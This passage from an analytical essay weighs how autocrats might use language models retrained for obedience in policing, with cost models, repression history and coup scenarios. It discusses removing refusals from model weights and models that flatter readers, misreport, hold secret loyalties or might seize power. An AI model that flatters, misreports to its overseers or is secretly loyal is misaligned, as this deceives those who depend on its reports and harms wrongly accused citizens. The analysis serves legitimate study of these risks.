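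Police action can also destroy the evidence of a mistake. If the model wrongly names Orsk as an organiser and the police detain her before the next march, nobody learns whether she would have led it. If she confesses under pressure, the police will count her confession as confirmation even if the report was false. If the model instead clears a real organiser, the police stop watching her and never record what she does next. The model then looks accurate because its accusations appear confirmed and nobody checks the people it cleared.

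Police can check some of a model's outputs against events. If it predicts a march in a certain square on Sunday, officers can go and look. A force can also plant invented files for which it knows the right answers, some containing a trap such as the ambiguous date 05/04. These files have to resemble real ones closely, or they may not trigger the fault. They test whether the model reads files faithfully, but not whether its judgements about real people are correct.

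Where no right answer exists, a force can at least compare models. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* does this by measuring how far each model that a company has adjusted departs from a group of its peers. An inspector can then start with the files on which the models disagree. However, the result depends on which peers are chosen, and agreement proves little if the models share a fault. For example, several Chinese models trained to avoid the same subjects might all leave the same fact out of a summary.

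### What skill can fix

A technically strong state could avoid most of the damage from careless training. OpenAI's team showed that experts can remove nearly all of a model's refusals without lowering its scores. The state could also start from a robust model, select good training examples, train a matched control, and test the result on its own forms. It could add steering towards honesty for internal reports. Judging by the laboratory results, broad misalignment would then be rare on ordinary questions, though perhaps not on files that resemble the training data.

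A weaker state could copy some of these methods. Mixing in good examples is cheap, and the original version of a downloadable model is usually free. But if the state uses an obedient model published by a stranger, it cannot screen the training data or guess the triggers, and it may not have the staff to examine the weights. It might run a few standard tests, see good scores, and start using the model. A fault that affects one report in a thousand would probably go unnoticed for a long time, and so might a much more common fault that appears only in political cases.

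Both states need people who can recognise an honest case summary and are free to say so. The good examples in these experiments came from public collections of ordinary requests, which may keep a model decent in general conversation but do not show it how to report weak evidence against a suspect. To teach that, a ministry has to write examples in which the officer expected a charge but the summary's writer concluded that the evidence did not support one. Better engineering cannot make up for a lack of such summaries in the ministry's archive if its staff are afraid to write new ones.

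## Which errors cost the ruler and which fall on others

Autocrats have long had trouble with officials who are afraid to report honestly. A model retrained for obedience could make this problem worse, but many of its mistakes would hurt citizens rather than the ruler, so unreliable tools may not deter rulers from repression.

### What fear hides

Greek cities sent the Roman emperor Nero every prize they had for lyre playing, and he announced that only the Greeks really listened to music. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, uses the story to show that a dictator cannot know whether people worship him or only pretend to because of his power over them. The more they fear him, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him. A harsher ruler therefore knows less about his subjects and has more reason to feel insecure.

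In late 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest, and was visibly shocked when it jeered. Within four days he was dead. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, begin with this scene and then work out when fear really leaves a ruler less secure. In their model, a popular ruler always receives public support. An unpopular one receives it anyway with probability q, which rises with repression. If the ruler is popular with probability p before anyone sees the crowd, then after it cheers the probability is

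p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose p is 40%. In a mild regime where q is 10%, cheering raises the probability to 87%. In a harsh regime where q is 80%, cheering raises it only to 45%, so the ruler learns almost nothing.

A ruler who can't tell whether a cheering crowd is sincere can call out the security forces, which is expensive and may be unnecessary, or trust the crowd and risk being overthrown. In the model, very repressive rulers call out the forces whatever the crowd does, because they don't believe the cheering and already have the forces on the payroll. Moderately repressive rulers may gamble that they are popular, as Ceaușescu did, so false good news is most dangerous to them. Partly rigged elections can help such a ruler, because winning a vote he could have lost is more convincing evidence of support than applause.

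Even an honest and skilful enforcement model does not remove this problem. If people post only what they think is safe, an accurate summary of their posts will not show the ruler what they really think.

### Telling the boss what he believes

Officials may distort their reports for reasons other than fear. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that workers have an incentive to agree with a supervisor who judges their work subjectively. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a blog post about the paper, explains the mechanism. A boss wants to know some number X. He has a rough estimate, B, and pays an employee for a better one, S. If nobody will ever learn X, the boss can judge S only by how close it is to B. Rewarding closeness encourages the employee to work hard, because careful estimates of the same thing tend to agree, but it also rewards him for finding out what the boss thinks.

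Suppose a police chief privately expects 2,000 people at a march, but his analyst's evidence points to 6,000. If the analyst doesn't know the chief's view, he does best to report 6,000, because that is also his best guess at what the chief's information would suggest. If he knows it, he does best to report 2,000, and the chief will probably take this as confirmation.

Overcoming Bias says that bosses of yes-men usually make their opinions clear, even though a chief who wanted the truth would keep his to himself. It suggests that they do this because they have bosses too, and a manager whose subordinates disagree with him looks incompetent to the people above him. A police hierarchy may have many levels of such managers between the officer and the ruler.

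*"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that flattery is avoidable in theory, because a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. Prendergast found that a firm may do better by giving up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. The nearest equivalent for an enforcement model is to avoid training it on officers' ratings, since small models trained to please a customer became much less truthful.

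The model's output also reaches the ruler through officials. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that local officials may suppress alerts when the leadership demands stability and exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. If the resulting figures come from a computer, leaders may trust them more than they would trust the officials.

### Software that learns from frightened people

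The political scientist Eddie Yang tested how far a shortage of dissent to learn from harms censorship software, a problem he calls the "authoritarian data problem" or the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a Chinese company's model for detecting politically sensitive content. The more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurate the software was. Yang's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, says the drop was larger in times of crisis, when people reveal more of what they think. Censors also need the software most at those times.

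Giving the software more data of the same kind barely helped, but adding Twitter posts by Chinese speakers improved its accuracy significantly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks such posts can fill only part of the gap, because the coded language people use on Weibo may not resemble what they write on Twitter.

Yang's result may hold less strongly for today's language models. Their training text may include uncensored Chinese writing, unless the developer has filtered it out, and this could let them recognise criticism that people on Weibo no longer dare to post.

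A ruler also has sources of information besides the software. A reader commenting on Farrell's article objected that the Chinese government has stayed in power since 1949 with the help of informants and local officials, and probably can continue to. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments also run petition systems and opinion polls that only officials may read. These let a ruler check the software's output, although people may be just as careful with a government pollster as they are online.

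### Where to set the threshold

Even with good data, the police have to decide how suspicious someone must look before they act. Lowering that threshold catches opponents they would otherwise miss, but also more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma. It is severe because active opponents are rare.

In a hypothetical country of 1,000,000 people, 1,000 organise illegal marches. A model flags 900 of the organisers and 1% of everyone else, which is 9,990 innocent people. About 8% of the people on its list are organisers. If retraining damaged the model so that it had to flag 5% of innocent people to catch the same 900 organisers, its list would have 50,850 names, and under 2% of them would be organisers.

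The police could raise the damaged model's threshold until it again flags only 1% of innocent people, but it would then catch fewer organisers. The last row of the table shows the results if it caught 600.

| Model | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Innocent people flagged | Organisers as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Damaged, low threshold | 900 | 100 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
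| Damaged, high threshold | 600 | 400 | 9,990 | 5.7% |

The threshold therefore determines whether the model's errors mainly harm innocent people or the ruler. At the low threshold, the model flags about 40,000 more innocent people, and the ruler is no worse protected as long as the police can deal with everyone on the list. At the high threshold, 300 more organisers stay free.

Because police time is limited, a ruler can't shift all the harm from the model's errors onto citizens. If officers can investigate only 10,000 of the people flagged, chosen at random, they will find about 826 organisers on the original model's list and about 177 on the damaged model's longer list. A ruler who detains everyone on the list avoids this problem but needs many more cells.

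A good enough model can make both kinds of error small. If it caught the same 900 organisers and flagged only 0.01% of innocent people, it would produce a list of about 1,000 names, 90% of them organisers. Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they argue that better AI cannot solve the dilemma, on the grounds that no amount of computing power changes the arithmetic of rare events. Some trade-off would remain, though, especially as people learned to leave their phones at home or invented new slang.

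They also predict "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control, provokes a backlash and abruptly loosens it. Their main example is China's covid health codes, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status and could confine people with the wrong colour to their homes. After nationwide protests in November 2022, the government dropped many of its covid restrictions. The protests are good evidence that mass restrictions can provoke resistance, but weaker evidence about prediction errors, because people were protesting against the lockdowns in general. In Henan province, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest, a deliberate abuse that a more accurate system would not have prevented.

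### Who pays for a misreport

The calibration dilemma covers people the software wrongly flags or misses. A model that writes reports can also mislead the ruler about his successes and popularity.

| Misreport | Who suffers first | What it can cost the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| False accusation of a citizen | The citizen | Police time, and possibly resistance |
| False accusation of an official | The official | A weaker state, or a coup |
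| Missed plot | The ruler | His power |
| Invented success | The ruler | Time to deal with a problem he thinks he has solved |
| Flattery | The ruler | A realistic idea of his support |

Xinjiang shows how many doubtful accusations a state may accept. *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019), a leaked Chinese government document, reports that the region's surveillance platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in four areas during one week in June 2017. After checks, the authorities placed 706 in criminal detention and sent 15,683 to "education and training". Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018) reports that the authorities hold people in such centres indefinitely, without charge or trial. A further 2,096 people flagged that week came under preventive surveillance, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*.

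Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analysed a list of detainees from Aksu, one of the four areas. It concluded that the vast majority of the detainees flagged by the platform had been held for lawful, non-violent behaviour. This would be a terrible record for a system meant to find terrorists, but detaining harmless people may have served the authorities well if they aimed to frighten a whole population out of its religious and social habits.

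People who believe the software sees everything censor themselves even when nobody is watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this fearful obedience a "dictator's dividend". But frightened people also hide their discontent, so a ruler who uses false accusations to intimidate them learns less about how many oppose him.

*Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) quotes Stalin telling Soviet citizens to report suspicions even if they were right only 5% of the time. The original model in the invented country meets that standard, because 8% of the people on its list are organisers, but the damaged model with the low threshold does not. Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the secret police, told his officers it was better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one spy to escape. The original model flags about eleven innocent people for each organiser it catches.

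The Soviet leadership cared more about false accusations when they interfered with its plans. During the campaign against richer peasants in 1930, the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, warned officials not to target middle peasants, because targeting them would make it harder to collectivise farming. In the terror of 1937 and 1938, prisoners' relatives sent prosecutors 50,000 to 60,000 letters a month saying the prisoners were innocent, and the authorities largely ignored them.

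False accusations within the state can hurt the ruler himself. In those same two years, Stalin's police arrested over half of the country's high-ranking officers. Alexei Zakharov and Konstantin Sonin found systematic evidence that the terror contributed to the army's failures when Germany invaded in 1941, according to the Harris School of Public Policy. Sonin (2025) adds that starting a purge can provoke a coup, as happened in Uganda in 1971 and Pakistan in 1999. A ruler therefore has much more reason to worry about a model's accuracy when it screens his generals than when it screens schoolteachers.

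Flattery can hurt a ruler just as much. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical paper, argues that repression and bad decisions reinforce each other, partly because a ruler with more to lose puts loyalty before competence. It cites Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait as disastrous decisions by dictators whose better-informed subordinates could not stop them.

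The same fault in a model can cause both errors that harm citizens and errors that harm the ruler, so he may not be able to accept the first kind and avoid the second. A model that has learned to please its reader may wrongly tell an officer who wants to charge Orsk that she led the march, and Orsk goes to prison. It may then tell a minister who wants good news that the marches are over, so he sends the riot police home while the marches continue.

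### Whether unreliable tools deter repression

If rulers suffered all the harm from a model's errors, an unreliable model might lead them to repress less. Gregory and colleagues partly support this idea. In their model of a dictator choosing between repression and democracy, worse information about enemies makes repression less attractive. But once he has chosen repression, worse information means more victims.

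In the model, a share α of the population are enemies, and the ruler can survive only if that share is no more than θ. The secret police correctly label each person as an enemy or not with probability ρ. Among the people they label as enemies, the share of real ones is

h = ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α))

and the share of the population that the ruler has to kill or imprison is

m = (α − θ) / (h − θ)

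Suppose 10% of people are enemies and the ruler can tolerate 5%. Let h be the share of people labeled enemies who really are enemies. If the police label people with 90% accuracy, h is 0.5 and he removes about 11% of the population, half of them innocent. If their accuracy falls to 80%, h is about 0.31 and he removes about 19%, more than two thirds of them innocent, so the number of innocent victims more than doubles.

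This calculation assumes that punishing innocent people creates no new enemies. Many people would object that it does, because citizens who see the innocent punished learn that obedience won't keep them safe. The size of this effect depends on the error rates. In the invented country, the original model flags 90% of organisers and 1% of everyone else, so becoming an organiser raises a citizen's risk of being flagged by 89 percentage points. With the damaged model, the increase is 85 points at the low threshold and 59 at the high one. By this narrow measure, missing organisers weakens the reason to obey much more than flagging innocent people does. But citizens don't know these rates, and someone whose brother has been wrongly imprisoned may be too angry to weigh the risks.

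The evidence on backlash is mixed. Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, studied 14 districts of Chechnya from 2000 to 2012, using reports by the human rights group Memorial. His main estimate is that an average district had fewer than one rebel attack in the month after a month with no government operations, 18 after a month with 100 operations, and fewer than one after a month with 250. He found a similar rise and fall in most of the 71 countries he examined. Few governments use enough violence to start suppressing rebellion, so most of the repression he observed was in the range that provokes it.

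Zhukov's explanation suggests that poor information won't necessarily restrain a government. He writes that "Violence is a substitute for information". A government that cannot tell rebels from bystanders can still deter people from helping the rebels if it hurts enough of both. In one of his two analyses, governments with many secret police agencies reached the turning point at 5.7 standard deviations above the average level of violence, compared with 11.5 for the others. This is only a correlation, and it comes from armed conflicts, where people may behave differently from citizens deciding whether to march.

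Other studies have mixed findings on whether repression increases resistance. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, Dugan and Chenoweth found that Israeli repression was associated with more Palestinian attacks, especially when it affected the general population. START (2012), a review of research on deterring extremists, cites a study of Chechnya by Lyall in which rebel attacks fell as indiscriminate violence became more likely. *Collective Action Under Repressive Conditions* (Zeineddine, 2025) notes that some researchers have linked repression to more protest, others to less, and others to no change.

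Indiscriminate repression may even discourage opposition by improving some people's prospects. In JOP Blog's *Preventive Indiscriminate Repression*, the political scientist Jessica Sun points out that if the state jails a businessman at random, someone else may get his property or contracts and so have more to lose by joining the opposition. In her theoretical model, making targeted repression easier can lead a government to use more indiscriminate repression as well. A more reliable AI enforcement model would therefore not necessarily make repression more precise.

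An unreliable model is most likely to restrain a ruler who has few police, is vulnerable to a backlash and needs to know where the real threats are. A ruler willing to detain everyone the model flags has much less reason to hold back, although he still needs accurate reports about his own generals. Under him, a less accurate model may put more innocent people in prison.

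## How a ruler would choose between people, unmodified models and retrained ones

A ruler who doubts a retrained model still needs an enforcer, and the traditional choice is a police officer. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI gives autocrats great powers of surveillance but that they still depend on people to use force, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. The ruler therefore has to compare retrained models, unmodified models and officers, which all fail in different ways. With some plausible invented numbers, refusal editing serves the ruler better than an unmodified model, while compliance training does so only where false reports do the ruler little harm. Neither method makes a model loyal to him in particular, so a rival who gets hold of it can use it just as well.

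### Able officers and loyal ones

An enforcement model can take over some of the reading and writing, but people still have to make the arrests. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, Iran's government had installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women breaking the dress code, but the cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting in all 31 provinces. The government survived in January 2026 by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

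Disobedience is most dangerous to a ruler when it comes from his secret police. Scharpf and Gläßel note in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* that a ruler commonly falls when his secret police refuse orders, because the refusal shows rivals and other security forces that he is weak. Secret police are also hard for him to monitor, since they work in secret and are experts in spying.

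A ruler might choose loyal officers over able ones. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued that rulers fear clever subordinates, who could use their skill to overthrow them. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls theirs the first model of this trade-off in autocracies. Zakharov suggested in 2016 that able officers may also do nothing when the ruler is in danger, because they expect any successor to need them. McMahon and Slantchev disagree with Egorov and Sonin. They think a ruler always does better with skilled guards, provided he limits their resources, and hires incompetent ones only by mistake. Scharpf and Gläßel say that nobody has tested these theories systematically, because the main factors in them are hard to measure.

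Scharpf and Gläßel studied who joins the secret police, using data on all 4,287 officers who served under Argentina's dictatorship between 1975 and 1983. Officers who had done badly early in their careers were more likely to join Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit that directed the disappearance of thousands of people. These officers were stuck in rank and at risk of discharge, and since more successful officers avoided the battalion's work, doing it was a chance to prove their commitment.

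The study shows who joined the secret police but not whether they obeyed better once inside, and a poor start in the army does not prove that someone is bad at secret police work. Still, the study suggests that a ruler can often find people who need the job enough to do it, so human disobedience may be a smaller obstacle than Lian implies. The University of Copenhagen (2026) reports that Scharpf sees similar career pressure in American agencies such as ICE and the FBI.

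### Whether a retrained model repeats the trade-off

Retraining a model for obedience can also make it less skilled, which only partly resembles the old trade-off between loyalty and ability in officers. An able officer is dangerous because he could use his ability to do things like organise a plot, so a ruler who appoints a dull general gets some safety in return. A retrained model loses skill as a side effect of changes to its weights, and the ruler gains nothing when it starts misreading dates.

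He can also sometimes avoid all or most of the loss, as OpenAI's team and the makers of the edited military model did. He has no comparable way to make a brilliant general incapable of plotting.

Officers and models are more alike when it comes to truthful reporting. Scharpf and Gläßel quote a Uruguayan officer who said the authorities rewarded repressive zeal with promotions or postings. An officer who notices this has a reason to report more subversives than there are, and a model rewarded for arrests could learn to do the same.

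A ruler has fewer ways to discipline a model than a person. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that strong states rely on virtues such as loyalty and sacrifice to motivate their agents, which a model can only simulate, and that nobody can put a model on trial or in prison. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their masters but have no built-in respect for the law. Such agents do not innately fear punishment, so they might carry out an order that a soldier would refuse.

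This suits a ruler who wants illegal orders carried out. It also means he cannot frighten a model into telling him the truth, but he may not lose much, since fear is one of the main reasons officials lie to him. He can instead test, retrain or replace the model, which requires people with the right skills.

### Putting a price on false reports

Whether a retrained model is worth having depends on how much obedience it adds and how much its false reports cost. Suppose a ruler gives a model many similar orders. Let c be the share it carries out and v the value to him of each. Let f be the share of orders that lead to a false report, ℓ his average loss from each false report, and k the cost of checking, spread over all the orders. The average value of an order is then

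value = c·v − f·ℓ − k

The theory in *Dictators and Their Viziers* is only a rough guide to this choice. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, a 2013 Moscow Times column by a co-author of the paper, calls the theory a "toy model", like the simple pictures of atoms in school physics. Such models give an idea of how things work but are often useless for precise forecasts.

The table uses invented numbers. It sets k at 0.05 for all three models and v at 1, so every other quantity is in units of one successful order.

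| Model | c | f | Value per order | If ℓ = 0.5 | If ℓ = 2 | If ℓ = 5 | If ℓ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 − 0.05ℓ | 0.525 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Compliance-trained | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.93 − 0.15ℓ | 0.855 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.57 |
| Edited | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 − 0.05ℓ | 0.825 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Compared with the unmodified model, the compliance-trained one gains 0.38 from extra obedience and loses 0.10ℓ from extra false reports, so it is better only if ℓ is below 3.8. At that threshold, a false report does as much harm as about four successful orders do good. The edited model beats the unmodified one by 0.30 at any ℓ, because it is more obedient and misreports no more often. It also beats the compliance-trained model unless ℓ is below 0.8.

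The same ruler might therefore want different models for different jobs. If he is screening posts to frighten a whole population, a false accusation may waste only a little police time, and the compliance-trained model is the best of the three. If he wants to know whether his generals are plotting, ℓ could be 100 or more. At 100, the edited model is worth −4.15 per order and the unmodified one −4.45, so he would do better to use neither.

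The result depends heavily on f. In Halloran's test of council summaries, compliance training raised one model's f from 31% to 78%. With those values, the training would be worthwhile only if ℓ were below about 0.8. But the book passages in Halloran's training data may have caused much of that increase. If better training kept f at 5%, the compliance-trained model would be the best of the three at any ℓ.

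The figure of 60% for the unmodified model is just as uncertain. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, which tests how leading models handle authoritarian requests, some models refused direct requests, but whether a model refused depended on how the tester presented the task. If officers could raise the unmodified model's compliance to 80% by rewording their orders, compliance training would be worthwhile only if ℓ were below 1.8, and the edited model's lead would shrink to 0.10.

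The ruler also has to know f, and he may have to get it from the people who built the model. Suppose ℓ is 5 and they tell him that the compliance-trained model misreports only 5% of the time. He would value it at 0.68 per order and choose it over the edited model, which is worth 0.60. If the true rate is 15%, the compliance-trained model is worth only 0.18, and he has chosen the worst of the three options.

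By the same formula, officers who carry out 90% of orders, misreport on 10% and cost 0.40 per order in wages and supervision are worth 0.50 − 0.10ℓ, which is less than the unmodified model at any ℓ. If they cost only 0.05 per order, they are worth 0.85 − 0.10ℓ and beat the unmodified model as long as ℓ is below 6. However, the formula leaves out two important differences, which are that officers can do physical tasks such as knocking on a door and that they can join a coup.

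### What he could do about the false reports

Given these numbers, the obvious choice is to edit the model instead of training it to comply. This takes one or two engineers, who could refuse or leak, but their work is soon done. The edited model's advantage may be smaller in practice. In Young's tests, only about three quarters of the replies that weren't refusals seemed to fulfill the request. If the same were true here, the edited model would carry out about 68% of its orders instead of 90%, and its advantage over the unmodified model would fall from 0.30 to less than 0.08.

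The ruler could also use separate models for acting and reporting. In Orsk's case, an obedient model would draft the charge, and an unmodified one, not told what the officer hoped to find, would read the original file and report to the officer's superior. It would need the original file because the obedient model's account might leave out her phone.

The office behind the "cyber special operations" ended up with a similar arrangement. ChatGPT had refused to help its user plan a campaign, but the user later brought it a status report on that campaign. From the report, OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead, and it was able to publish an account. Using an unmodified commercial model therefore involves an outside company that can refuse to serve the government and expose what it is doing. The government could keep the company out by running both models on its own machines,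 but the reporting model might refuse to describe some of the abuses, and an officer would have to write those reports.

Human checks bring back more people. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes human oversight as costly but still the gold standard, and points out that riskier tasks need more of it. Suppose checking a report costs 0.30 and catches 80% of false ones in time to avoid the loss. Checking every report pays if

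0.30 < 0.8·f·ℓ

If ℓ is 5, the checks save 0.60 per order for the compliance-trained model but only 0.20 for the other two. They raise the compliance-trained model's value from 0.18 to 0.48, which is still less than the edited model's value without checks.

Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that such checks create a bottleneck, because alerts pile up and AI begins to lose the speed and scale that made it attractive. If a model writes 10,000 reports a day and a checker can read 50, the ministry needs 200 checkers, all of whom see secret files every day. If each independently has a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Checking only one report in twenty would take ten people and lower the chance of a leak to about 10%, but the ministry would miss most of the false reports.

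A ruler could also use models only where the results are easy to check. Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI can reliably confirm a suspect's identity, but is far less reliable at picking out risky people among millions whom the state has no particular reason to suspect. Safer jobs for a language model might include translating a message or finding every file that mentions a certain address. Officers would still make the open-ended judgements where a mistake would hurt the ruler most, such as whether a general is disloyal, so the people who remain would be in the most sensitive jobs.

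The ruler also has to keep those officers in practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that once AI has replaced human expertise, a government finds it hard to take the work back because it has lost the necessary skills and already spent so much on the system. If a ministry dismisses its analysts and then discovers that the model misreports, it may have nobody left who can write accurate summaries.

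Finally, he could pay for better training. If that produced a model with c = 0.98 and f = 0.05, it would be worth 0.08 more per order than the edited one. Over a million orders, the gain would be worth the same as 80,000 successful orders, so a large state could afford to spend a lot on it and a small one could not. The work needs a skilled team that sees the training examples and therefore knows what the government wants the model to do. Its members could refuse, leak what they know or emigrate, and they would be best placed to make the model serve someone else.

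### Obedience and allegiance

A loyal model would carry out the ruler's orders and refuse his rivals', so it must be able to refuse some orders. If a government edits the weights to remove all refusals, the change applies to every user, and the model will obey whoever is using it. A general who seized the data centre could start using the model to profile the ruler's supporters the next morning.

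A human secret police is harder to take over than an enforcement model. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, says that the Securitate, Ceaușescu's secret police, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers at its height. Someone who wanted to turn the Securitate against Ceaușescu would have had to win over many of these people, any of whom might have reported him. Someone who wants to use an enforcement model against a ruler needs a password or a copy of the weights, and the ruler might never notice that the weights were copied.

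The added risk of a coup can outweigh the gain from obedience. Suppose retraining a model brings a gain equivalent to 0.30 successful orders for each order given, and the government gives 100,000 orders a year. The yearly gain is then equivalent to 30,000 successful orders. If the obedient model also raises the yearly chance of a successful coup by one percentage point, retraining is worthwhile only if the ruler considers losing power less bad than losing 3 million successful orders, or 30 years' worth. A ruler who expects to be executed after a coup may well consider it worse than that.

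A ruler can protect the model with passwords, hardware keys and logs, but the people who look after these become worth bribing. He could also train the model to refuse anyone who cannot prove they have his authority. It would still obey a rival with stolen credentials, because it receives only what the computer passes to it. Such training might also bring back refusals he doesn't want, as Halloran's further training of edited models did. None of the experiments tested whether a model could be trained to refuse everyone except its owner.

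A model can also be loyal to the wrong person. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe models that appear to serve an institution but secretly serve someone else, as a human spy does. They thought it would be very difficult at the time to build a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system undetected, but expected this to become much easier as AI improved. They worried mainly about the heads of AI companies, but also mentioned officials and foreign adversaries. A ruler who downloads an obedient model from a stranger has little chance of confirming that it has no such loyalty.

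A rival might not need to control many systems. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview by Filan, Davidson says that a plotter might succeed with 10% of AI systems secretly loyal to him, as long as the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. He is talking about future systems powerful enough to help in a coup, including military ones. But the same reasoning suggests that a model that refuses to take sides would be little help to a ruler who needs defending.

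### A ruler without henchmen

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect loyal AI to remove an important check on power. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, whose reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has limited what rulers could do throughout history. AI systems loyal to one person could replace those people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that even obedient security forces restrain a government, because a government that antagonises them too much risks being overthrown or left undefended. Automation weakens this restraint too.

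Davidson and his colleagues' argument is about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and in its most extreme form about robots that can replace soldiers. A model that screens posts replaces some clerks who might have leaked, but the ruler still needs riot police, who might refuse to shoot. Davidson and his colleagues also don't assume that the AI will be truly loyal. They think a leader might unwittingly use systems that only appeared to obey him to stage a coup, and that these systems might later seize power themselves.

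In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari stresses the danger that powerful subordinates pose to a ruler. He says that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but that dozens of emperors were assassinated, overthrown or manipulated by their subordinates. An autocrat who relies on AI, he argues, takes on a subordinate that he cannot control and that may become far more powerful than he is. Autocrats also tend to be paranoid, which Harari thinks makes them easy to manipulate. In the Spotmedia interview, he contrasts this with the United States, where an AI that learned to manipulate the president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press.

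The comparison with Roman generals is weaker than it sounds, because the generals wanted power for themselves and no experiment with retrained models shows one trying to take over a government. Even without such ambitions, a model can mislead a ruler by telling him what he hopes to hear. Harari argues more convincingly that a ruler's mistakes are much harder to correct when he makes all the decisions and nobody can overrule him, whether those mistakes began with a scheming adviser or a flattering summary.

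Niu (2026) describes a more gradual version of this, called "chancellorization" after the officials of imperial China. The ruler keeps his formal authority, but the capacity to govern passes to a system whose work he cannot verify. This could happen without a coup or an AI that seeks power. AI can also make failures less visible to the public without reducing the underlying risks. Niu's argument rests on history and theory, not on observations of governments that use AI.

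These accounts are compatible. Davidson and his colleagues are mainly concerned with whether anyone will refuse the ruler's orders, and Harari and Niu with whether he still understands and controls what is done in his name. A ruler could have fewer disobedient officers and worse information at the same time. His information could also worsen first, since that requires only that he rely on a model's reports, while replacing soldiers requires machines that can do their work.

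Replacing disobedient people with a model can leave a ruler less informed about public support, because he can learn about it from their refusals. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the public supports him or has turned against him. His officers come from that public, and each refuses an order to break up a protest 5% of the time if it supports him and 30% of the time if it does not. If ten officers decide independently and none refuses, the probability that the public has turned against him falls from 50% to about 5%. If three refuse, it rises to about 96%. A model that refuses 2% of its orders regardless of the public mood leaves the probability at 50%, however many orders it carries out.
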